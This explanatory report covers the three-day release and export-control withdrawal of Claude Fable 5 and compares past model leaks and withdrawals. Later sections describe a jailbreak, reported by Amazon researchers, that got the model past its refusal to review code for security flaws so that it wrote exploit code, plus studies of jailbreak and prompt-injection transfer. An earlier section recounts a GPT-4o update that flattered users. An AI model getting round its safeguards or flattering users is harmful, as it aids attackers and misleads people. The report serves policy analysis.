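# What leaks from a frontier AI model during a brief public release

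## Claude Fable 5's three days in public

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a large language model, to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US Commerce Department put it under export controls, and Anthropic switched it off for every customer. The model became available again on 1 July. While it was off, users still had any of its output they had saved.

### What users of a hosted model receive

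Fable 5 is a *hosted* model, meaning that it runs on servers belonging to Anthropic or a cloud company, and users receive its answers but not a copy of the model. Customers could reach it through Anthropic's apps and platform or, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable*, through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry.

Users did not get Fable 5's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model and determine how it turns one text into another. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. Some companies release *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone may download, but Anthropic has never published Fable 5's.

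In a typical exchange, meaning one request and its answer, the request goes to the server, where the model reads the *system prompt* (the developer's standing instructions) and then the request. The model reads and writes in *tokens*, units of text that are often only part of a word, and produces its answer one token at a time. Many models first work through the request in a *reasoning trace*, which the developer can hide or show only in summary. *Classifiers*, smaller AI systems, check the request and the answer and can block either. The user receives text. When a user has the model work for hours on a software project, the result is a much longer record of every request, answer, tool call and tool result. A saved record of this kind is called a *trace*.

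Switching off a hosted model ends all new exchanges with it, because nobody outside the developer has the weights. It doesn't affect the text users already have.

According to Mayer Brown's law-firm briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department's export bureau issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export, so long as no technology or source code changes hands. A January 2025 rule extended export controls to model weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. A bill now before Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the bureau has none today. Under the older view, a foreign customer who used Fable 5 had not received the model, but the June directive treated access itself as subject to control.

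### One model, two products

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the launch, the two models have the same weights but different safeguards. Mythos 5 had its cybersecurity safeguards lifted and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend critical software. It replaced Claude Mythos Preview, which a similarly small group had been using since April.

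Fable 5 was open to the public. Developers and companies could pay by the token, and subscribers to Anthropic's paid plans got it at no extra cost, an offer that was supposed to run until 22 June. Anthropic later described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. That is probably the number of people who had access, and fewer must have tried it in the three days.

Fable 5's classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model or get help building a rival one. The apps sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, and notified the user. This is called a *fallback*. When programmers called the model directly, flagged requests were blocked by default. At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well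 as Mythos 5. So, outside a few restricted subjects, the public could use the most capable model Anthropic had ever trained.

Both products cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output. A long answer of 10,000 tokens therefore cost 50 cents. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* put Opus 4.8 at half that, $5 and $25. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the main rival, cost $5 and $30, according to The Next Web's *Fable 5 was beating GPT 5.5 on every major benchmark*.

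The system card compares the models on dozens of tests, and three of the coding tests give a fair idea of the range of improvement. SWE-bench Pro consists of real problems from actively maintained software projects. FrontierCode, by the coding company Cognition, also checks whether a solution meets its project's standards, and Diamond is one of its harder subsets. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks for a model working at a command line.

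| Model | SWE-bench Pro | FrontierCode Diamond | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.0% | 29.3% | 84.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.3% | – | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 13.4% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 58.6% | 5.7% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 54.2% | – | 70.7% |

Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by more than 21 points on SWE-bench Pro and scored about five times as high on FrontierCode Diamond. Press reports, including The Decoder's, gave Fable 5's SWE-bench Pro score as 80.3%, which is the Mythos 5 score. On Terminal-Bench, the lead nearly vanished because a safeguard cut in during 20.9% of the trials and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the work. The 84.3% score therefore reflects both models, and some of what people collected in June under the name of Fable 5 will also have come from Opus 4.8.

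Claude Fable 5 came second on APEX-Agents, a test of AI agents on professional tasks. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports a score of 45.0%, against 49.6% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, with margins of error of about four points on each. On difficult programming, however, no other model on general sale that week came close to it.

### Release, withdrawal and return

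According to a source close to Anthropic in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, the company had told the government several times that the release was coming, and the government had not objected. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells its models through its cloud, told officials that its researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model to give answers its safeguards should block. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it on a call with White House officials about another matter and then, at their suggestion, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the same day. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

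Accounts of Friday 12 June conflict. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1pm Eastern time that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. Both sources are unnamed and have an obvious stake in their versions. Later events are clearer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21pm. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it cut off everyone's access by about 10pm.

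The *release window*, the time between public release and withdrawal, was therefore between 70 and 94 hours, depending on when the model went live on the Tuesday. Up to four and a half of those hours came after the order arrived.

Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, covered in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. The list of approved organisations had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 stayed offline for a few more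 days, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. It came back with an extra classifier that blocks the technique Amazon had reported. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often than before.

### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

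Lutnick's letter of 12 June cited the risk of diversion. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The next day, David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the government had acted reluctantly, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

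Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same things without one. It argued that no developer could release a new model under that standard. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. The government has not conceded the principle. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision was based on an evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

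The word *dissemination* can apply to a model whose weights stay on the server if the text that users receive can carry some of the model's ability. A well-known way to transfer ability through text is *distillation*, which is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This is usually done by *supervised fine-tuning*, which is further training of a model to reproduce example answers, here the teacher's. In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries tasks and its developer adjusts it according to how the attempts score. This doesn't require a teacher's answers, although a teacher can help by writing tasks or marking attempts. None of these methods requires the teacher's weights.

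Concern about distillation may have played a part in the decision. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one person familiar with the matter who said the controls stemmed partly from a suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Tom's Hardware described the concern that such a group might distil or reverse-engineer the model. The evidence for this is weak. According to Fortune (2026), it was unclear how the government came to suspect this, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their talks. It is also uncertain whether the source meant Mythos or Fable, since Sacks referred to Fable as the commercial name of Mythos.

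The worry would remain without that one group, because anybody with an account could save what Fable 5 wrote between 9 and 12 June, and very many people had accounts. How much of the model's capability did those answers contain, as finished work, reusable prompts, or text for training another model? If they contained a good deal of it, was there any point in restricting the model afterwards?

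## What a withdrawal can and cannot take back: earlier leaks compared

Developers had withdrawn AI models, or lost control of them, several times before Fable 5. The press called many of these episodes leaks, but quite different things got out, and the developer's chance of taking them back depended mostly on what they were.

### Weights, access, outputs and knowledge

Four things can leave a developer: a model's weights, access to the model, its outputs, and the knowledge that something can be done.

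To withdraw a model, the developer can delete its own download page and ask other websites to delete theirs, but the weights will still work for anyone who has already copied them.

*Access* means being able to send the model new requests. The developer of a hosted model can end access at any moment, for one customer or for all of them, but it has to know about an intruder to cut off that intruder alone. Fortune (2026) relayed a report in April that an unauthorised group had been using Claude Mythos Preview continuously since its release, and Anthropic said it was looking into a claim of access through an outside vendor's systems. Shutting a model down for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, cuts off such a group even if nobody has noticed it.

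*Outputs* are the answers, code, pictures or videos that the model has already made. Users keep what they have saved, but a withdrawal stops them from generating more.

*Knowledge* ranges from the fact that a model can do something to a full recipe for building one. An accidental data leak in March 2026 revealed that Anthropic was testing a new model, which the company then acknowledged was a "step change" in capabilities (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). The leak gave nobody access to the model, but rivals learned that a large improvement was within reach, and no withdrawal can take that knowledge back. It is hard to say how much this helps them. It may help a competitor decide where to spend money, but nearly all the work remains to be done.

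A copy of the weights differs in kind from any number of saved answers, because someone with the weights can get answers to new questions. The model is in effect a function *f* that turns a request *x* into an answer *f(x)*, if we ignore the randomness in most models' answers. Someone with the weights can compute *f(x)* for any *x*, as often as they like. Saved answers are only a list of pairs, from (*x*₁, *f*(*x*₁)) to (*x*ₙ, *f*(*x*ₙ)), covering what people asked while the model was up. Getting new answers from that list requires distillation, which means training another model on it, and that model will be a different function that agrees with *f* to some degree. The weights themselves can be copied any number of times without loss.

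Whoever holds the weights also controls the model. They can train it further and run it without the developer's classifiers, logs and account bans, which stay on the developer's servers. The files are easy enough to move. VibeVoice, a speech model that Microsoft released in 2025, has a version with about 7 billion *parameters* (the individual numbers that make up the weights). It takes up 19 gigabytes, or about 11 in a high-quality compressed form, according to cstr's *VibeVoice 7B GGUF*. Running a model can be harder. *VibeVoice 7B GGUF* also reports that this version needs about ten seconds on an ordinary processor to produce one second of speech. A model in Fable 5's class would presumably need far more hardware than most people own.

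Outputs can still do harm after a model is withdrawn. A single answer, such as working attack code, can be exactly what a government wants to keep from people, and then it hardly matters that whoever has it can't query the model again.

### Weights that got out

In late February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights only to researchers it approved. On 3 March a download link appeared on the anonymous message board 4chan. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* called LLaMA the most powerful language model then available to the public. The files spread by BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down.

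By 14 March a version of LLaMA was running on an old Pixel 5 phone at one second per token (Willison, *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*). At about the same time, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) described in *Alpaca* a chatbot they had made at Stanford by training the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, for less than $600. In their preliminary tests it behaved much like OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Alpaca isn't clear evidence of the leak's effects, because Meta was also supplying the weights to approved researchers. The Stanford team was waiting for Meta's guidance before publishing Alpaca's own weights (AI Business, *That Was Fast*).

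Meta (2023) sent a takedown notice to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on 20 March through a firm called OpSec Online. The notice asked GitHub to remove a repository that helped people download LLaMA, and GitHub applied it to a network of 403 repositories, made up of the original and its copies. That is the only effect of removal that anyone has counted, and the torrents didn't depend on GitHub. In a US Senate (2023) letter to Meta's chief executive that June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained that bad actors would always have such a model once it was out, whereas a company could update and control a model it ran centrally. At that stage they could point only to modest misuse, with people using LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder.

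Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA had ended up in the worst position of all, still fairly closed to the general public "but accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". Most attempts to pull weights back have this problem, because only the people who respect the takedown lose the model. Meta changed course in July 2023 and published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for general download.

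Stanford closed Alpaca's public demo on 21 March, citing hosting costs and weak content filters, but left the training data and code on GitHub. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) puts the closure less than a week after the release, but the team's announcement is dated 13 March, so eight days is more likely. By 16 March, the hosting company Replicate had trained its own copy and published the steps, which took a few hours on one or more rented chips, according to Willison (2023) in *Train and run Stanford Alpaca on your own machine*. Closing the demo made the chatbot less convenient to use, but anyone who could get LLaMA and follow the instructions could still have it.

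The next big leak was a model called "miqu", which appeared in January 2024 on 4chan and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. On 31 January Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, said in a post reproduced by TechBriefly (2024) that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model, built by retraining Llama 2. The copy was *quantised*, meaning that its weights were stored less precisely to save space, and it carried a watermark. The Decoder reported that it still matched or beat Mistral's best open-weight model in most of the tests that users ran, and that on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. The watermark may have helped Mistral to trace the leak, but it didn't stop the file from working. Mensch publicly hinted that something better was on the way, and Mistral Large followed in February. There was no known takedown whose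 effect could be measured.

Microsoft then lost control of a model within hours. In mid-April 2024 a team at its research laboratory in China published WizardLM-2, a retrained version of a Mistral model, and deleted it the same day. OctoAI, a company that hosted open models for customers, dated the announcement to Monday 15 April, while a report by The Information, quoted on Slashdot, dated the publication to Tuesday. On Tuesday the team apologised for missing the toxicity test that Microsoft requires, in a post that Android Authority reproduced. By then several people had downloaded the weights and put them back on GitHub and Hugging Face, and 404 Media concluded that nobody could now remove the model from the internet. OctoAI kept offering its copy to the public under another name and ran a toxicity test itself.

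VibeVoice is the only case with useful numbers. It turns a script into up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four speakers, and it can imitate a voice from a short recording. Microsoft published it on 25 August 2025, according to the log in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). According to the log of a volunteer project, vibevoice-community (2025), the 7-billion-parameter weights followed the next day, and Microsoft had taken down both the code and the models by 4 September. On 5 September Microsoft restored the official page without the speech code and stated there that people had used the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". The installation section of the documentation, *VibeVoice-TTS*, now reads "Disabled due to widespread misuse".

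The model had been online for about ten days. The volunteers made their backup on 4 September, which Microsoft's MIT licence allowed, since it lets anyone copy, change and republish the material. Meta could send GitHub a copyright notice over LLaMA, but Microsoft had given up that option by using this licence. The volunteers also added code for training the model, so users could adapt it to a new voice or language. On Hugging Face, a user called aoi-ot posted another copy of the large version, which showed 18,200 downloads that September, about eight days after its last update. In 2026 the site still had a version of the withdrawn model for a widely used programming library, posted by an account called vibevoice with instructions for cloning a voice.

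The removal may have reduced use. Microsoft went on offering a smaller version, with 1.5 billion parameters, and in 2026 the Hugging Face page for Microsoft's *VibeVoice* showed 35,100 downloads of it. One set of compressed copies of the withdrawn version had 1,890 downloads in a month. These figures don't establish that most people settled for the approved model, because a small model runs on cheaper hardware and would attract more users anyway, other copies of the large one exist, and download counts don't measure the number of users. Microsoft had more control over what it released next, and it left the voice-cloning component out of its real-time speech model of December 2025.

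### Access that ended

On 26 November 2024, a group of artists testing Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, opened it to the public to protest how the company treated them. They published access to Sora's *API*, the interface through which other programs send requests to a model (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*), although headlines described a leaked model. Their web page passed visitors' requests to OpenAI's servers using the testers' own credentials.

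Anyone could type a description and, after a long wait in a queue, get a video of up to ten seconds. TechCrunch reported that the page had stopped working by 12:01pm Eastern time, and the artists said that OpenAI had suspended all early testers after three hours. After that, nobody outside OpenAI could make another video. The demo videos also disappeared from Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), but users had already posted clips on X, most of them with OpenAI's watermark. No one built a rival video generator from the short clips made that morning, and it's hard to see how anyone could have.

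OpenAI released Sora to paying customers two weeks later. It closed the app and website on 26 April 2026, with the API to follow in September. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* advises users to export their videos before the company deletes their data. Even in an orderly shutdown, the outputs outlast the model if users save them in time.

The GPT-4o episode is closer to Fable 5 in length and scale. OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and, more worryingly, tended to endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the behaviour, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The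 episode lasted roughly five days from the start of the rollout to the end of the rollback.

OpenAI's rollback was about as complete as a withdrawal gets. OpenAI could change the model's behaviour for everyone overnight and replace it a day later without users doing anything, and nobody could keep the old update running at home. Microsoft couldn't do this with VibeVoice once people had the files. But the rollback didn't remove the advice that people had read over the weekend, or undo anything they had done because of it, and OpenAI gave no figures for either. Few people would have wanted to copy that version anyway, since its distinguishing feature was a fault. OpenAI said afterwards that it would test for flattery before releasing further updates.

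Meta's Galactica is harder to classify. Meta presented this language model for scientists with a public demo on 15 November 2022, and users soon got it to write fluent, authoritative-sounding nonsense. Meta closed the demo on 17 November. Press accounts, such as the one quoted in Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*, put its run at three days, which is correct only if you count both the first and last days.

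Meta withdrew only the demo of Galactica. The team said its models were still available to researchers who wanted to learn more or reproduce the results. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) took this to mean that researchers had to ask for access, while Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, wrote that the code remained open to anyone. On either reading, people with some technical skill could still use Galactica after the demo closed, but the casual public could not. Closing the demo probably prevented most further embarrassing screenshots, but it did very little to keep the model from someone determined to use it. Galactica soon received little attention, and Meta released LLaMA three months later to a list of approved researchers, with no public demo.

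### The cases side by side

In the table, "time available" runs from the first release or leak to the developer's attempt to remove it.

| Case | Time available | What people kept | What they did with it | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica demo (November 2022) | 2–3 days | Answers; weights also stayed available | Published its errors | Ended easy public use only |
| LLaMA (March 2023) | 17 days from the leak to Meta's notice | Weights | Ran it on phones, trained chatbots | 403 GitHub repositories disabled; torrents unaffected |
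| Alpaca demo (March 2023) | About 8 days | Training data and code | Retrained the model | Ended easy public use only |
| miqu (January 2024) | No known removal | Compressed weights | Tested it against other models | None to measure |
| WizardLM-2 (April 2024) | A few hours | Weights | Re-uploaded and hosted it | None measured; copies stayed online |
| Sora access (November 2024) | About 3 hours | Short videos | Posted them on X | Ended all new use |
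| GPT-4o update (April 2025) | About 4 days | Conversations | No known copying | Ended all new use |
| VibeVoice, large version (August 2025) | About 9 days | Weights and code | Added training code, made compressed versions | Possibly less use; copies still online in 2026 |

When a release included the model's weights, its length hardly mattered. WizardLM-2 was up for hours and VibeVoice for more than a week, and copies of both survived, because one complete download is enough to supply everyone else. Length matters much more for a hosted model, since each output requires a request, which takes time and usually money. A model open to every paying customer for three days could produce vastly more than the handful of clips that Sora produced in three hours with a queue.

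Fable 5 belongs with Sora and the GPT-4o update. Its weights are not known to have left Anthropic, so switching it off on 12 June ended all new use. A customer's employee who wanted to share the model, like the one in Mistral's case, could have posted saved answers or a password, but the password would have stopped working that day.

The absence of a public copy of Fable 5's weights is weaker evidence against a theft than against a leak. The LLaMA and miqu leaks became known because somebody posted the weights publicly, but a thief who wanted a model for private use, or for a government, would have good reason to keep quiet. Such a theft wouldn't need a public release, though, because Mythos 5 has the same weights, and they were on Anthropic's servers before 9 June and after 12 June too.

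The older cases are a poor guide to the value of Fable 5's saved outputs. Sora's visitors came away with ten-second videos, Galactica's with jokes and screenshots, and GPT-4o's users with conversations that OpenAI regretted. None of these releases gave the public several days with the best programming model on sale, at a price companies would pay to have it work for hours on their own software.

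## What users keep without training a model: finished work and prompts

The programs, designs and reports that users had saved from Fable 5 stayed useful while the model was off, but the prompts behind them were useful only if another model could follow them.

### Finished work

*Claude Fable 5*, a post in the newsletter AI Blew My Mind, lists more than 25 things that people said they made in the first 72 hours. The author found many of them on social media and did not verify them all. One user reported making a working computer model of a V8 engine in under ten minutes. Another had Fable 5 design an actuator (a motor unit with its own gearbox), animate the gears and check them for collisions. This took about 30 minutes and 400,000 tokens, which cost at most $20 even at the higher price for output. Gabriel Tsuruta built a public web app that estimates a product's climate impact from a photograph.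 John Holman left the model to build and test a benchmarking program overnight, which took ten to twelve hours and well over 100 million tokens.

A dashboard that Fable 5 built for the author kept running after the model was withdrawn. The author, who isn't a developer, had tried for months to get earlier models to build one that showed readership figures from several platforms. The obstacle was Substack, a newsletter service with no public API. Fable 5 opened a browser, had the author log in once, identified the requests the statistics page sent in the background, and then made the same requests itself. The dashboard runs on the author's own server and updates every morning. It will presumably break when Substack changes those requests, and the author will then need a model or a programmer to repair it.

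A program is useful for as long as it runs, which is longer if somebody can maintain it. An engineering design keeps its value for as long as anyone wants to make the part, which may be decades. An analysis of a market or a competitor goes out of date as the facts change, often within months.

A list of software flaws can lose its value much more suddenly. An attacker can use a flaw until the software's maker patches it, and after that only against people who haven't installed the patch. The patch can also help attackers for a while because, as Anthropic notes, they can sometimes work out an attack from a published patch or flaw report. A government worried about such a list would have to get the flaws patched, since withdrawing the model that wrote it would not help. Anthropic intended Fable 5's classifiers to block the automatic writing of attack code and searches for flaws that other widely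 available models cannot find, so the most dangerous lists should have been rare. None of the projects that AI Blew My Mind describes is such a list.

It is also unclear how much of this work needed Fable 5. When one user showed off a horror game made from a single prompt, the top commenters suspected that the model had remixed existing code for similar games. The dashboard is better evidence that Fable 5 was needed, because its author had failed with other models, but this is only one person's experience, and those models were months older.

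Suppose Ana has saved a hundred good answers from Fable 5, and Ben has saved nothing but can still use the model. If each answer is 10,000 tokens long, Ben can replace Ana's collection for about $50, provided he knows what to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one. Ana can't buy access to the model at any price. When a new problem comes up, she can search her answers for one close enough to adapt, while Ben can describe the problem to the model, point out what is wrong with the reply and ask again. He can also ask why one of Ana's programs has stopped working.

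Ana's collection can be useful for more than the cases she asked about if some of the answers are programs. A program that cleans up badly formatted spreadsheets will work on spreadsheets created after Fable 5 wrote it, so she hardly needs the model for that job. But each program does only its own job, and she had to think of that job while the model was still available.

### System prompts, working methods and jailbreaks

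A prompt contains instructions but not the ability to carry them out, so if the model is gone, the prompt's usefulness depends on what another model can do with it. This usefulness varies a good deal among system prompts, the working methods that users share, and jailbreaks.

System prompts give away the least. Anthropic publishes its own and doesn't treat getting Claude to reveal one as a security problem. Willison (2026) reproduced a passage about the Fable 5 suspension from the system prompt of a later model, Claude Opus 5. It gives the dates, instructs the model to confirm them matter-of-factly, and explains that the model has no other information about these events because they happened after its training data ends. A rival could paste all of this into its own system prompt. Its model could then state the dates and might imitate Claude's manner, but it would be no better at programming.

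If a weaker model can get some of Fable 5's ability without any training, the most likely way is through saved working methods. Many users now keep these as *skills*, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference material, that a model loads when a task calls for them. During the release window, Hans van Gent made one for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to AI Blew My Mind. At the end of a session, it instructs the model to review what happened and save useful facts, corrections and procedures to the user's settings for next time. Christopher Duffy had Fable 5 update dozens of existing skills in one evening, alongside eight other jobs. These files stay on the user's computer, and other models can read them.

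Research suggests that skills often work on models other than the one that wrote them. *SkillCommit* (2026) tested skills on Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, across four tasks. Skills written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised its accuracy by 20.78 percentage points on average. Skills written by a larger Qwen model raised it by 26.28 points, so the gain didn't depend on one of the most capable models writing the skills. *WikiSkill* (2026) tested skills from small models on a larger one. On the LiveMath benchmark, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 33.0% without skills, 67.5% with skills developed by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 73.9% with skills developed by a 27-billion-parameter one. A skill written by Fable 5 may therefore not be especially valuable, since even a 4-billion-parameter model can write skills that double a much larger model's score.

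The file's contents matter more. *WikiSkill* reports that general procedures carry over between models, while workarounds for one model's quirks can make another model perform worse. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) likewise found the largest gains where a skill spells out how to do the task.

The model using the skill also has to be good enough to follow it. In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the same skills to strong and weak models and found that the strong ones gained much more. In one example, the strong model inspected its material before starting and verified the result, although the skill didn't mention either step. The weak model skipped both and failed.

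Lan and colleagues measured how far two such procedures differ. They broke each run into steps and gave every step a general role, such as preparation or checking, and a specific name. They then paired up the steps of the two runs in order. A pair costs nothing if the role and name both match, 0.5 if only the role matches, 0.75 if only the name matches and 1 if neither does, and a step without a partner costs 1. The difference between a run of *m* steps and a run of *n* steps is

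difference = (lowest possible total cost) / (*m* + *n*),

which is 0 for identical procedures and 1 if no steps can be paired. In their worked example, two runs of five steps each had a total cost of 4, so the difference was 4/10, or 0.4.

They used these comparisons to write the missing steps into the skill, which significantly raised the weak models' pass rates on three benchmarks without any training. Their method needs the strong model only at the start, to solve 20 practice tasks per benchmark. After that, only the weak model has to run again. So somebody who had saved complete Fable 5 sessions could in principle keep improving a skill for a weaker model after the withdrawal. Some users published such sessions. A skill file alone is much less useful for this, because it leaves out the steps that the strong model took unprompted.

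Short pieces of advice transfer less than whole procedures. Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026), in *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, looked for programming problems where letting a small model reason before answering changed whether it got the answer right. They had two versions of GPT-5.4 work out why and condense the lessons into advice that added about 56 tokens to the original prompt. With this advice, and without reasoning first, the small models' pass rates rose by 3.5 points on average. When the advice came from a different model, the average gain was only 1.3 points, and average pass rates fell slightly on two of the four kinds of task.

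In their tests, full reasoning raised the two Qwen models' scores by about 21 points on average, and giving the models the advice instead recovered about 4.5 of those points. For Google's two Gemma models, reasoning added only about 4 points, and the advice recovered more than half of them. Good instructions seem able to close much of a small gap between models but little of a large one, though this evidence comes from only four small models.

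A prompt tuned automatically for one model may help or hurt another. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved tuned system prompts between models on a test of logical inference, and accuracy fell by 1.4% on average. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reported better results on chess puzzles, where 31 of 49 transfers helped, 16 hurt and two changed nothing. In one of those transfers, a prompt tuned for a weaker model raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.49% to 17.59%.

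A jailbreak removes a restriction but adds no ability, so a Fable 5 jailbreak that also works on a weaker model gives the user only what the weaker model can do. Some jailbreaks work on many companies' models. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of security flaws, warned of one that affected the products of eight AI companies and another that affected those of seven, though it considered them of low severity on their own. Other attacks work on few models. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed 2,809 attacks on AI agents that handle payments against 14 models, excluding a level where the prompt told the agent to comply. Only 83 of the attacks beat any model, and none beat more than five. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which people hid instructions in emails, code and web pages for an AI agent to read.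 In that competition, 95 of the attacks that beat a Qwen model did not work on any closed model.

The most effective jailbreak can differ even between two models trained on the same data. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared small models that had the same training data and safety training but different random starting conditions. The best of 91 jailbreak templates for one model was also the best for its counterpart in only 27% of pairs. But the prompts that most often got past one model's refusals still got past the other's about 93% as often. These models had about a billion parameters and no separate classifiers, so the results are only a rough guide to Fable 5, where a jailbreak has to get past classifiers as well as the model's own training.

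### The Amazon report

The jailbreak that led to the June directive came from researchers at Amazon. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read their report at Anthropic's request and described it in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws, plus new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but they found a way around the refusal. According to Anthropic, the model then identified a number of flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

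This finished work was almost useless to an attacker because the catalogued flaws were already public and the planted ones existed only in the researchers' own code. The main worry was that somebody could use the same method to find unknown flaws in other code.

Anthropic then gave the same material to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. This is good evidence that the answers in the report were not exceptional. It is weaker evidence that the method was harmless, because a test that several models pass doesn't show how much better the strongest one would do on harder code. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, although it reviewed the evidence with the government and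 Amazon.

Moussouris thought the directive was misguided. She argued that defenders need a model that can find flaws, repair them and test the repairs, and that no one can remove that ability without making the model worse at defence. She told The Atlantic that this was "the model working as intended", in a passage Willison quoted, and that Anthropic was not paying her. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive. She appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. The security professionals who signed the open letter against the controls had not read it, so their signatures are weak evidence of what it contained.

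Officials described a much more serious workaround, found by Amazon and five other companies, that opened up the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Tom's Hardware reported that Sacks argued a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. In *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic*, a White House spokesperson told Wong (2026) that the jailbreak "was very serious" but that the details were classified.

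Much of the officials' complaint was about Anthropic's attitude. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company had insisted from the start that there was no real issue. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. Axios also reported that the administration viewed Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", which does not answer her technical argument.

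Anthropic and Moussouris have the better case on the public evidence. Anthropic named the models it tested and described what they could do, while the officials have published nothing to support their claim about Mythos 5's full abilities. The classified details, or the findings of the other five companies, might still change this assessment.

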